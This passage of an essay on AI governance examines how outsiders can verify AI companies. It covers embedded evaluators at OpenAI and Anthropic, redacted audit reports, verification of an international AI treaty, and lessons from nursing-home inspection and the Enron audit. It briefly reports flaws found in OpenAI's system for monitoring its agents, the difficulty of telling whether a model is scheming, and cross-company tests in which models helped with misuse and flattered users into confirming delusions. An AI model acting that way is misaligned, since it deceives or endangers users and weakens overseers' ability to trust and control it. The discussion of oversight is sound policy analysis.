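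Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, until the company dismissed him and two other safety researchers. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The three have reasons to be critical of their former employer, but they also know more than most people about how it treats evaluators. According to the blogger thezvi, Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access during the week he left, and that no colleague could explain why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

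OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to meet employees not on the approved list and seek formal statements about things they have learnt informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

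The lack of settled standards does not explain why OpenAI promised employee-like access in September, though it is a fair reason to start with a limited pilot. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and gave METR broader access a month earlier. OpenAI could have called its programme a first stage towards the September pledge and set a date for the rest, which critics could then have held it to.

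The four assessments may still produce valuable evidence about models. Thezvi welcomes them as useful work by credible organisations, but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei gave such checks as the main purpose of embedded evaluators. Even if all four assessors publish favourable reports, the hospital will have learnt almost nothing about whether OpenAI would promptly report a break-in.

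In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (3 December), thezvi concludes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving the full employee-like access it promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Anthropic seems much closer to doing so. By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, METR's work there appears to be moving towards AAL-2, since it covers the company's practices as well as its models. Most of OpenAI's programme looks more like a deep version of AAL-1.

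Amodei now wants the law to require such access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the industry as a whole. A legal duty would stop a company from narrowing the terms of access or ending it when it became uncomfortable, which is when voluntary access is weakest.

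### Time and redactions

Evaluators also need time. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than those of human researchers. An audit this short can find important things, but its failure to find something is weak evidence that it isn't there.

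Readers also need to know what a company has removed from a report. From 21 July to 11 August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

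METR handled this better in an earlier pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing further that was important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can then rely on those conclusions without seeing the redacted material. This statement is more useful than many pages of disclosure because readers learn from it whether the missing parts matter.

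### What can states verify about each other?

A government that holds dangerous AI may be harder to inspect than a company, because no outside authority can compel it to allow inspections. Amodei has proposed an international speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve their successors with little or no human involvement. Infobae reports that he compared this proposal to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and said the limit was at the very edge of what is possible.

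The 1972 SALT agreement capped the number of missile launchers, because satellites could count silos and submarines. Each government also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and the agreement left warheads uncapped. An AI treaty could likewise limit very large data centres, which satellites can find from their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment.

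A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. They might be training a new model, running AI agents that carry out research, or answering customers' questions. Checking a limit on self-improvement requires knowing which. Under its own trial rule, for example, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Satellite images couldn't show whether it was complying. The rule also permits safety research during those days, so an inspector would have to judge what each experiment was for.

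Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political feasibility of an agreement may depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are cautiously hopeful that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to check compliance in AI work involving thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. But engineers have yet to build some of the technology or test it against determined cheating.

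If the six methods were independent and each missed a violation half the time, all six would miss it only about once in 64 attempts. But a government controls its own buildings, chips and citizens, so it might defeat several methods at once. It could move the work to a secret site with unmonitored chips and staff it with people too frightened to talk. The more computing power the work needed, the harder this would be to hide. If researchers found ways to train dangerous models with far fewer chips, a treaty based on monitoring large data centres would become less and less effective.

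The methods would also become available at different times. States can already use satellites, and they could interview staff and protect whistleblowers as soon as they agreed to, since neither needs new hardware. Monitoring devices would first have to withstand tampering, and chips with built-in security features would have to replace or outnumber those already in use. A government that wanted an agreement next year would therefore have to settle for rules about large, visible facilities and leave limits on particular kinds of research until later.

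Secrecy makes inspection between rival states harder than inspection of companies. Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture from METR, a nonprofit it chose and bound by contract. A government would presumably withhold far more from an adversary's inspectors, who might use what they learnt to steal the model or attack it. The monitoring devices would therefore have to confirm compliance without revealing what was being computed. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered it infeasible to rule out serious deception by a single company that cooperates with its auditors, and deception by a hostile government would be much harder to rule out.

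States can exchange information without verifying it. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for taking steps towards an incident reporting hotline with China. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but the side receiving a report would still have to decide whether to believe it.

### What no inspection settles

Inspectors mainly find what they know to look for. Chiodo suggested to Krywko that auditors should sample a model's behaviour without giving it any sign that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that this does not let auditors anticipate new problems. An inspector can therefore give the hospital good evidence that the model didn't attack anyone last month, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable version will do next year. She can also report that the company follows its safety rules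 without knowing whether they are strict enough. Deciding whether they are requires scientific judgement about the danger, and experts may disagree.

She also cannot tell what the managers' characters are from their records. A selfish company that has not yet faced a large enough temptation has the same record as a conscientious one, so O'Neill's point that people must judge where they have no guarantee applies here. The two companies would pass the same audits equally often, which makes *t* and *u* equal in Bayes' formula. If the hospital's staff began 80 per cent sure which kind of company they were dealing with, they would still be 80 per cent sure after a hundred clean audits.

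## Does checking people make them less trustworthy?

Inspections could change a conscientious company even if inspectors can't tell it from a selfish one that has never faced a large temptation. Suppose an engineer at the AI company has always reported odd results because she worries about places like the hospital. Her employer then makes her file a form for each one, and a reviewer scores the forms. She may start to report only what the form requires. Economists call it *crowding out* when outside control weakens a person's own motive to behave well. If the effect is strong, a government could make a steward less trustworthy by adding checks.

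### Working for the target

In her Reith Lectures, O'Neill described how audit had spread from finance to British schools, hospitals, universities and police forces over the previous two decades. Central bodies set targets, ranked institutions by their results and tied funding to the rankings. She argued that this often got in the way of the work it was meant to improve.

Officials tend to choose indicators that are easy to measure, and even the people who devise them know they are stand-ins for the real goal. A school that gains from high grades has a reason to pick the exam board with the easier papers. A hospital that must shorten its waiting list has a reason to favour the operations that shorten it fastest, even if other patients need treatment more. Doctors spend time on records instead of listening to patients, partly to protect themselves against far-fetched complaints. The public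 then criticises these people, who are only responding to their incentives. Some targets also conflict, so even honest managers have to fudge.

An AI regulator could easily repeat the mistake. If it ranked companies by how many safety tests they ran and how quickly they closed incident reports, companies would run many simple tests and close reports early. An engineer who spent three months trying to understand one strange result would lower her company's score.

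O'Neill would keep accountability but change its form to what she calls *intelligent accountability*. It leaves institutions some room to govern themselves in ways that suit their tasks, within a framework of financial and other reporting. Institutions explain their successes and failures to independent people with the time and experience to assess the evidence. Their reports need not be standardised or very detailed, since much of what matters is hard to count. Under this system, an AI company would explain why it thought a model was safe to release, and outside specialists would question its engineers and publish their own judgement.

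Her criticism relies on examples and on what professionals say about their work. She doesn't compare patients' care before and after the targets, and some patients presumably got their operations sooner. Her remedy also suits a school better than it suits a steward, because a school that misuses its freedom can't cause a catastrophe.

### Reasons that outsiders can follow

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks O'Neill underestimated the harm transparency can do. O'Neill worried that experts would invent reasons to give the public while carrying on as before. Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts may also change what they do, because many good expert reasons make no sense to outsiders. For example, a skilled paediatrician can see at a glance that a baby is ill from its colour, movement and eye contact, but she may be unable to state a rule she followed.

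Suppose a hospital makes a clinician explain to people without medical training why she admitted each baby. She might write down a reason that fits the official criteria instead of her real one, which Nguyen calls *deception*. She might admit only the babies whose illness she can document, which is *limitation*. Or she might come to look only for the signs listed on the form, which is *guidance*. Guidance does the most damage because she has stopped using her skill.

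Nguyen draws on research by sociologists and others to show that measures do guide the people being measured. When a magazine began to rank American law schools, administrators at first weighed their school's rank against other values. Within a decade, most had made rank their main goal. The United States State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would do worse on this measure.

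A safety researcher at an AI company might distrust a model after watching it for a month, even though it has passed every published test. If the company can delay a release only for reasons that the public or a busy board can follow, she has little to support a delay. After failing to get a few releases delayed, she may stop looking for anything the tests don't measure.

One way to avoid part of this problem is to require the company to give outsiders good evidence before it releases a model, but let a senior researcher delay the release for two weeks on a hunch. Some hunches would be wrong, and a researcher might occasionally delay a release because of a grudge, but a short delay does far less harm than a disaster.

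Nguyen accepts that surveillance is justified when the stakes are high enough and corruption is likely enough. He also thinks experts checking other experts intrude less than a public that lacks the training and time. A steward of dangerous AI clearly meets his condition about stakes, so his argument mainly concerns who should do the checking and what they should ask for.

### Inspections in Australian nursing homes

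The best evidence about checks on real organisations comes from nursing homes. In 1987 the Australian government took over inspecting them from the states and introduced 31 standards for residents' outcomes, such as good health care, privacy and safety. A team of at least two inspectors, one of them a nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. The team rated each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action, and discussed its ratings with the staff before completing its report.

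The criminologists John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai followed 410 of these homes. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), they reported that compliance improved where managers felt that inspectors treated them as trustworthy. Faulkner cites this work as showing that the new standards undermined the quality they were supposed to monitor. But inspectors visited all 410 homes, so the researchers couldn't compare them with uninspected homes. Their result is about how inspectors should treat the people they check. Even that is uncertain, because inspectors were more distrustful of homes at risk of slipping into poor care, and such homes might have done worse anyway.

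Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, examined which kinds of fair treatment mattered for compliance. Inspectors returned to 341 of the homes, usually after 18 to 20 months. Makkai and Braithwaite asked directors about six aspects of the process, starting after the first inspection with whether the ratings were accurate. After the second, they asked directors still in post about the other five, including whether the inspectors were consistent, impartial and respectful of their rights. Improved compliance was associated with only one of the six, the directors' sense that they had some control over the process, for instance because inspectors took notice of what they said.

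This is weak support for a general theory of fairness. Even if none of the six aspects mattered, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one passing the usual 5 per cent significance test, assuming the tests were independent. The directors also answered the questions about control after the second inspection, so those whose homes had just done well may have remembered the inspectors more kindly.

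Other results from the project count against the idea that checks simply destroy good motives. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, found partial support for the view that managers comply when they expect inspectors to detect failures, but no detectable effect from the likelihood or severity of punishment. They also compared inspection styles. Compliance improved after visits from teams that clearly disapproved of failures but aimed to restore managers to good standing, and fell after visits from teams that stigmatised managers. The results for tolerant teams were in between.

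The nursing homes were small, and the director who met the inspectors could often fix a problem herself. An evaluator at an AI company may build an excellent relationship with a safety researcher who has no say over releases. The company could also gain far more by cheating than a nursing home could.

Mining is a closer comparison, because it is dangerous and includes large companies. After a mining disaster in New South Wales, political pressure led inspectors to replace advice and persuasion with a much tougher approach based on deterrence. Gunningham and Sinclair concluded that persuasion can leave inspectors too close to the industry, but that the tough approach can be equally counterproductive. In *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, Gunningham (2009) adds that when trust broke down, people withheld information and accidents became harder to investigate. This should worry anyone designing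 checks on AI stewards, because outsiders learn much of what they know about a company's internal practices from its staff.

### Experiments on control

Researchers can measure crowding out more directly in a laboratory. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) paired players in a game. One player, the agent, had 120 points and chose how many to give up. The other, the principal, received two points for each point the agent gave up, and could require a minimum before the agent chose. A selfish agent would give nothing unless required to, so requiring a minimum should always earn the principal more points.

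Instead, most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum. Light control, a minimum of 5 points, lowered the average amount they gave from about 25 to about 12, while heavy control, a minimum of 20, raised it from 17 to about 25. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

The size of the effect is doubtful. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2010) repeated the versions with low and medium minimums three times, using 364 students. The results largely conflicted with the original ones, and the hidden costs were mostly small. Other economists reproduced the original effect, but it disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. That suggests people may mind a rule less if it also binds whoever imposes it, so an AI company's chief executive should probably go through the same security checks as the engineers.

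Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested a real penalty in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They counted late pickups at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging a small fine to parents who came more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled and stayed at that level after they dropped the fine, while the other four centres saw no such rise. Parents had apparently felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, but once there was a fine, they saw the extra time as something they were paying for.

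A regulator that charged an AI company a modest fine for each day's delay in reporting an intrusion might get the same result. Managers used to comparing costs would probably see the fine as a fee even sooner than the parents did. But the experiment tested a price, and the centres' staff could already see who was late, so we can learn little from it about how previously unobserved people respond when someone starts watching them. A much larger fine would also presumably have brought the parents in on time.

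None of these experiments involved a large organisation. The laboratory players were strangers with little money at stake, whereas an engineer has colleagues, a career and years to get used to a rule. She may resent a new log at first but stop minding it within a few months.

### How checks help honest staff

An honest employee may welcome a check because it gives her an excuse to refuse improper requests. Suppose the AI company's sales director wants an engineer to approve a customer who has not passed the usual vetting. If no outsider will ever know, she has to refuse on her own authority and perhaps accuse him of recklessness. If an outside evaluator reads the approvals every month, she can say that this one won't get through. She loses nothing by being checked, because she wanted to refuse anyway.

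Checks also prevent careless or dishonest colleagues from gaining an advantage. If an engineer who skips tests finishes first and wins promotion, conscientious engineers will learn to skip them too. An inspector who catches him protects the others' motive to do the work properly.

Faulkner explains why some checks offend. In his example, a shopkeeper leaves a friend in charge of the shop. The friend says there is nothing to worry about, but the shopkeeper turns on the security camera anyway. The friend would take this as a failure to trust him, because the shopkeeper has treated him as something to predict instead of taking his word. The friend would probably mind much less if the camera had been running for years and recorded everyone, including the shopkeeper.

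The same camera could reassure the shop's customers with almost no harm to the friend's motives. Faulkner thinks that the two kinds of trust usually support each other, because people who are more confident that someone will behave well find it easier to trust him in the fuller sense. If an AI company lets outsiders inspect its logs, the hospital may be readier to believe its warnings, and the company's engineers would surely prefer that to having people dismiss their work as marketing.

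### Small acts and large temptations

In the laboratory, an agent could show goodwill by giving up a few points, so we can infer very little about an executive who could sell a model for billions or use it to seize power. If goodwill alone would seldom withstand such a temptation, a check that weakened it would remove little protection. If the executive behaves well mainly because she fears losing customers, as Hardin's theory suggests, a check has little moral motive to displace, and it deters betrayal by making discovery more likely.

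Goodwill matters more in everyday work. A safe company depends on people who mention that a result looked odd, repeat a dull test, or admit that they misread a log. No inspector can demand all of this. The desire for others' good opinion, which Pettit describes, also encourages such acts, but people may care less about earning it if their manager holds every admission against them.

An invented example shows when crowding out would make checks do more harm than good. Suppose staff voluntarily report half of all dangerous faults, but report only a quarter once an inspector arrives, because they resent her. If she independently finds 60 per cent of faults, she and the staff together will find 70 per cent, up from half. They will find less than half only if she finds fewer than a third.

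So a competent inspector can offend people badly and still make the company safer, but a weak one who offends them might make it more dangerous. The danger is greatest where inspectors depend almost entirely on people volunteering information, as they do for signs of trouble that nobody has yet thought to test for. It therefore seems sensible to put strict, impersonal controls on the few acts that could lead to catastrophe, such as copying a model or giving someone access to it, and to leave researchers considerable freedom in how they investigate.

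Although a company can't take offence, its managers can, and their response can harm other people. Makkai and Braithwaite quote the director of an American nursing-home trade association as saying that owners who thought a fine unfair would take the money from food or medical supplies. An AI company might similarly take a fine out of its safety team's budget. The regulator could reduce this risk by deducting the penalty from executives' bonuses.

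Managers can also direct checks at the people with the least power. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) found that many of the rituals around nursing-home regulation disciplined vulnerable people. If an AI company logs every keystroke of its junior engineers but keeps no record of why the chief executive overruled them, it runs the full risk of crowding out the engineers' trustworthiness and has no check on the person who could do the most harm.

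### A checklist or an evaluator

Braithwaite and colleagues use the term *regulatory ritualism* for accepting official procedures while losing sight of their purpose. They describe an American nursing home that inspectors had required to write goals into residents' care plans. The staff complied by writing goals such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week". A doctor and a pharmacist had signed blank sheets in the home's drug records in advance, and many residents had been getting their sleeping pills at eight in the morning for three weeks.

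An auditor with a checklist could have ticked the box for care plans that include goals. At an AI company, the equivalent might be a rule that two engineers must approve every copy of a model. The auditor would see two signatures beside each entry, but an evaluator free to use her judgement could ask the second engineer what she looks at before signing and when she last refused. If the engineer signs the whole week's list on Friday afternoon, the evaluator learns that the rule gives no protection.

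Inspections that rely on judgement rather than a list of precise rules can still be consistent. Australia's nursing-home standards left a good deal to the inspectors, yet when independent inspectors rated the same 50 homes, their total scores agreed closely, with reliability between 0.93 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Politics of Legalism* (1995) describes Australian nursing-home law and practice as less formal than their American counterparts, which may reflect greater trust between government and industry. AI evaluators might not agree so closely, because experts know much more about decent care for old people than about how to tell whether a model is scheming.

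Checklists are still useful because some results, such as a matching fingerprint or an up-to-date list of who can open a vault, need no interpretation, and a hospital administrator can follow them. Rivals can also see that the auditor asked them all the same questions. But a company can prepare for a fixed list, and a list written in January may omit the main danger by June. An evaluator who can talk to employees freely, as METR's staff can at Anthropic, can more easily notice either problem and is closer to what O'Neill had in mind.

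An evaluator can also adjust to what she finds. Faulkner endorses John Braithwaite's proposal that regulators should trust first, while making clear that they will intervene more and more strongly if someone abuses that trust. She might accept an engineer's explanation of a missing record, ask for the raw logs if a second record is missing, and bring in investigators after a third. This is sensible for lapses that outsiders can put right, but it would be a poor way to guard against the theft of a dangerous model, because even one theft may be impossible to undo.

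An evaluator who relies on judgement also needs the courage to act on it. The inspectors of the American home thought it should probably close, but they responded weakly because a lawyer for another home had recently put them through an ordeal they did not want to repeat. Evaluators of an AI company could face the same pressure from lawyers that a home could not afford. One remedy is to decide in advance that a release will automatically wait if the evaluator reports that she could not confirm an important claim. She would then only need to report what she could not confirm, without leading a fight to stop the company.

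Pressure can also be friendly. *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, Makkai and Braithwaite's study of Australian nursing-home inspectors, distinguishes three ways in which inspectors can drift towards the people they regulate. They may identify with the industry, sympathise with a firm's particular difficulties in meeting the standards, or lack toughness. An evaluator who spends months among an AI company's engineers, and earns enough trust to hear about their worries, will be exposed to all three.

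## Who checks the auditors?

An evaluator who has come to like the engineers she inspects may start to read their logs too kindly. The hospital's staff couldn't see this happening, so they would want somebody to check her work. Her inspection moves the hospital's trust from the company to her, and each further check moves it to the next person. If every check needed another, no number of auditors would justify relying on the company.

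O'Neill doubts that this regress has a complete answer, and extra guardians can make matters worse. In a 1987 sociology paper, *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, Susan Shapiro argued that the rules, entry requirements and policing that societies use to protect dealings between strangers also create new opportunities for abuse. When a guardian fails, people often respond by trusting more guardians. A second auditor at the AI company, for instance, could also leak its secrets.

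To end the chain of checks, the hospital needs a last checker who has little to gain by lying, or a result that somebody can confirm without trusting the checker.

### What an audit is for

O'Neill began her 2009 lecture on auditing with flippant definitions of a good auditor. A manager wants one who comes promptly, signs anything and goes away. A shareholder wants one who is fast and cheap and never misses fraud, except perhaps when the fraud is profitable.

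O'Neill thinks an audit has two purposes. It should give managers a reason to behave well, because a bad report will have consequences for them, and it should give non-experts usable evidence about whom to trust. A confidential report to the company's board might frighten the managers but leave the hospital no better informed. A published grade might be easy for the hospital to understand, but the managers could learn how to earn it without making anything safer. O'Neill doesn't think an institution can serve the two purposes separately, with audits for professionals and public relations for everyone else. She also thinks an audit that leads people to trust the untrustworthy isn't worth having.

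She would like researchers to find out which forms of accountability improve conduct. That is harder than polling people about trust, and auditing of AI companies is too new to have produced much evidence of this kind.

### Making honesty cheap

*Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* (Labaree, 2026) presents an argument that the regress can stop after a step or two. Reputation keeps people honest only within the limits described earlier, but a well-designed institution requires much less of its guardians than of the people they guard. If it requires little enough of them, their reputations alone will make them do it, and nobody has to guard them.

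In the earlier example, the steward's relationships are worth 20, so the steward will cheat for 50. An auditor could act as a check on this steward even if her reputation is worth only 5, because she only has to report truthfully. If the extra work and awkward meetings amount to a loss of 1 for her, she will do it as long as she sees more than one chance in five that people would discover a false report. The steward can then lose far more than 5 because of her report.

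The argument fails if the steward can offer the auditor more than her reputation is worth. If her reputation is worth 5 to her, a steward that stands to gain 50 could offer her 10 to keep quiet. It can also influence her without a bribe, by lawfully paying her well under a contract that she knows is up for renewal.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, a Texas energy company that hid debts and losses in partnerships kept off its own accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep the client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of its methods, Andersen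 took him off Enron's business.

In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million since 1997, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

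Enron's fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. A firm that cared about its reputation should not have risked its whole business for so little, but Andersen did, and it lost the business. The partner who ran the Enron account in Houston had built his career on that one client, so he stood to lose far more than Andersen did if Enron left. Andersen's consulting work for Enron also made it easier for Enron to apply pressure. American companies have to tell investors when they change auditors, but Enron could have cut a consulting contract without telling anyone.

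Fees can't be the whole explanation, since other audit firms were also paid by their clients and most of the accounts they signed were not fraudulent. Accounting researchers have disagreed about whether auditors who sell consulting do worse audits, but Congress treated clients' payments as a large part of the problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. The partner in charge of an audit must be replaced after five years. The Act also created a board to inspect listed companies' auditors, who had largely policed themselves. The board gets most of its money from a compulsory levy, so no single company can punish it by withholding a fee.

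Companies still pay their own auditors, so the reform reduced the conflict of interest but did not end it. It also means that somebody has to check the inspectors. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council inspected the auditors. The Adam Smith Institute's *Who guards the guards?* describes how, after the construction company Carillion collapsed, two parliamentary committees accused the council of being timid and too close to the firms it regulated.

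### Guardians in a circle

John Braithwaite's *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice* (2006) proposes arranging guardians in a circle, where each checks the others, instead of a hierarchy. In a hierarchy, the only remedy for a corrupt guardian at the top is to put another one above. His subject is restorative justice, in which offenders, victims and their families meet to decide how to repair a harm. A prosecutor can check such a meeting, and a court, journalists or a human rights group can check the prosecutor.

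With the circle, the hospital no longer has to trust any particular guardian, but it still has to trust that they won't all fail together. Braithwaite worries that people who deliberate face to face may fall into groupthink, so he also wants a separate outside authority. He cites Declan Roche's survey of 25 restorative justice programmes in six countries, in which participants more often stopped outcomes that were too harsh, while courts and prosecutors more often corrected outcomes that were too lenient. If the same is true of AI evaluators who know one another well, they will be better at preventing unfair accusations than at pressing unwelcome ones.

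Rival evaluators could form part of such a circle, provided the steward doesn't choose among them. Suppose two out of ten evaluation firms are careless enough to pass a dishonest company. If a regulator assigns firms at random, the dishonest company gets a careless one 20 per cent of the time. If the company can choose, and knows which firms are careless, it gets one every time. Competing for the company's business also gives firms a reason to be lenient. The regulator could give them a reason to be rigorous by paying them to re-examine a sample of each other's reports, with a bonus for every serious error that a neutral panel confirmed.

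AI developers have also tested each other. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that each company gave the other special access to its public models in 2025, with some safety filters relaxed. Several OpenAI models were more willing to help with misuse, including giving instructions for making drugs and biological weapons, while Anthropic's models sometimes flattered users to the point of confirming their delusions. A rival has the expertise and a motive to look hard for problems, but it also has a motive to exaggerate them, and two companies that expect to test each other every year may agree to go easy on each other. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies described as unrelated to the tests.

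Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that some people think the competition is too fierce for that.

### Results that anyone can confirm

If an evaluator publishes her method and data, she knows that a hostile expert in another country can repeat the test. The hospital's staff need to know only that someone eager to expose a mistake has had the chance to look for one. They don't need to be able to repeat the test themselves.

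Some results don't depend on the tester's character. Two fingerprints of a model's file either match or differ, whether or not the person comparing them is honest. Planted faults, like the false log entries suggested earlier for testing a steward's overseers, can show how much an evaluator misses without anyone having to judge her integrity.

These methods end the regress only for narrow claims. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Somebody has to judge which settings resemble the conditions the hospital faces. Evaluators also can't publish everything, because a full account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers. The hospital will have to rely on particular people, who have seen evidence it can't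 see, for much of what it wants to know about an AI company.

### The evaluators' conditions

Six days after Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), dated 18 September. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

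1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company can redact only for a limited time and for listed reasons, such as security and customers' privacy.
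4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of their funding.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff privately.

Andersen would have failed the first condition because of its consulting work. Under the same rule, a large consultancy such as Accenture, whose AI business Anthropic has chosen as an evaluator, would have to show that it does no other significant business with Anthropic. But the condition still allows the company under evaluation to pay the evaluator an ordinary fee. Enron's audit fee did not formally depend on Andersen's findings, but Andersen could lose it at the next renewal, and that was enough to compromise its independence. The fourth condition partly closes this gap by demanding secure funding, though the signatories did not specify who should provide the money.

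None of the five conditions protects the employees who talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared searches of their personal phones. Whichever account is right, an evaluator working inside the company will learn less from engineers who believe Balesni's account.

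Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain work if companies accepted the letter's conditions. Others are professors with no obvious stake. OpenAI's November agreements do not meet all of the conditions, most clearly because they let OpenAI decide which of its staff the evaluators may meet.

### Who edits the report?

The condition about editorial control soon caused a dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators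 could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies are right that an evaluator could carry secrets to a competitor. One measure under discussion was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also prevent any one evaluator from comparing two companies side by side, which is one of the best ways to notice that something is missing.

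METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack shows that a company can influence a report even when it cannot veto it. The researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only on their third visit to OpenAI, after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information. The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but say they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access they eventually got, but admitted that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident influenced some of their choices in drafting, editing and redacting.

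They were candid to say so, and their motive was good, since future investigations might save lives. They still had something to lose by being honest, even though METR takes no money from frontier developers. OpenAI could refuse to let them in again, just as Enron could have dropped its auditor. Amodei wants a legal duty to admit evaluators, which would remove most of that pressure.

An opinion article in the Financial Express argues that a company should be free to correct facts in an evaluator's report but not to control the text. It suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to leave out of the public version, while the evaluator's conclusion and any serious disagreement stay on record. This adds another guardian, but one with a small, well-defined job. To make that job easier, the evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of her draft before the company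 sees it. The reviewer could then confirm that the draft she received was the original and compare it with later versions to see exactly what had changed.

### Friends and beliefs

Some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing safety groups are too close to the leading companies, Curi reports. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had just moved to METR. METR answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to assess their models.

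METR's reply about timing answers the specific charge, but it doesn't fully answer the general one that, in a small field, nearly everyone is the friend, former colleague or possible future employee of someone they assess. Accountants have the same problem, and Sarbanes-Oxley makes senior members of an audit team wait a year before taking a top finance job at the client. AI evaluators could accept a similar delay.

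Critics have also criticized evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Evaluators who have long expected disaster might see danger too readily, which is the opposite error from playing it down because they are too close to a company. We have no reason to think the two errors would cancel out in any given report.

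These ties matter less when others can see more of the evidence. If anyone can rerun a test, the tester's friends and beliefs are a poor reason to reject the result. They are a better reason for caution when an embedded evaluator bases a judgement on documents that nobody else will read. Excluding everyone with ties would leave few people with the necessary skills, and commercial firms that evaluate AI for clients have other kinds of ties. A company could instead pair evaluators who have different backgrounds and let each publish a dissent.

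### The White House Accord

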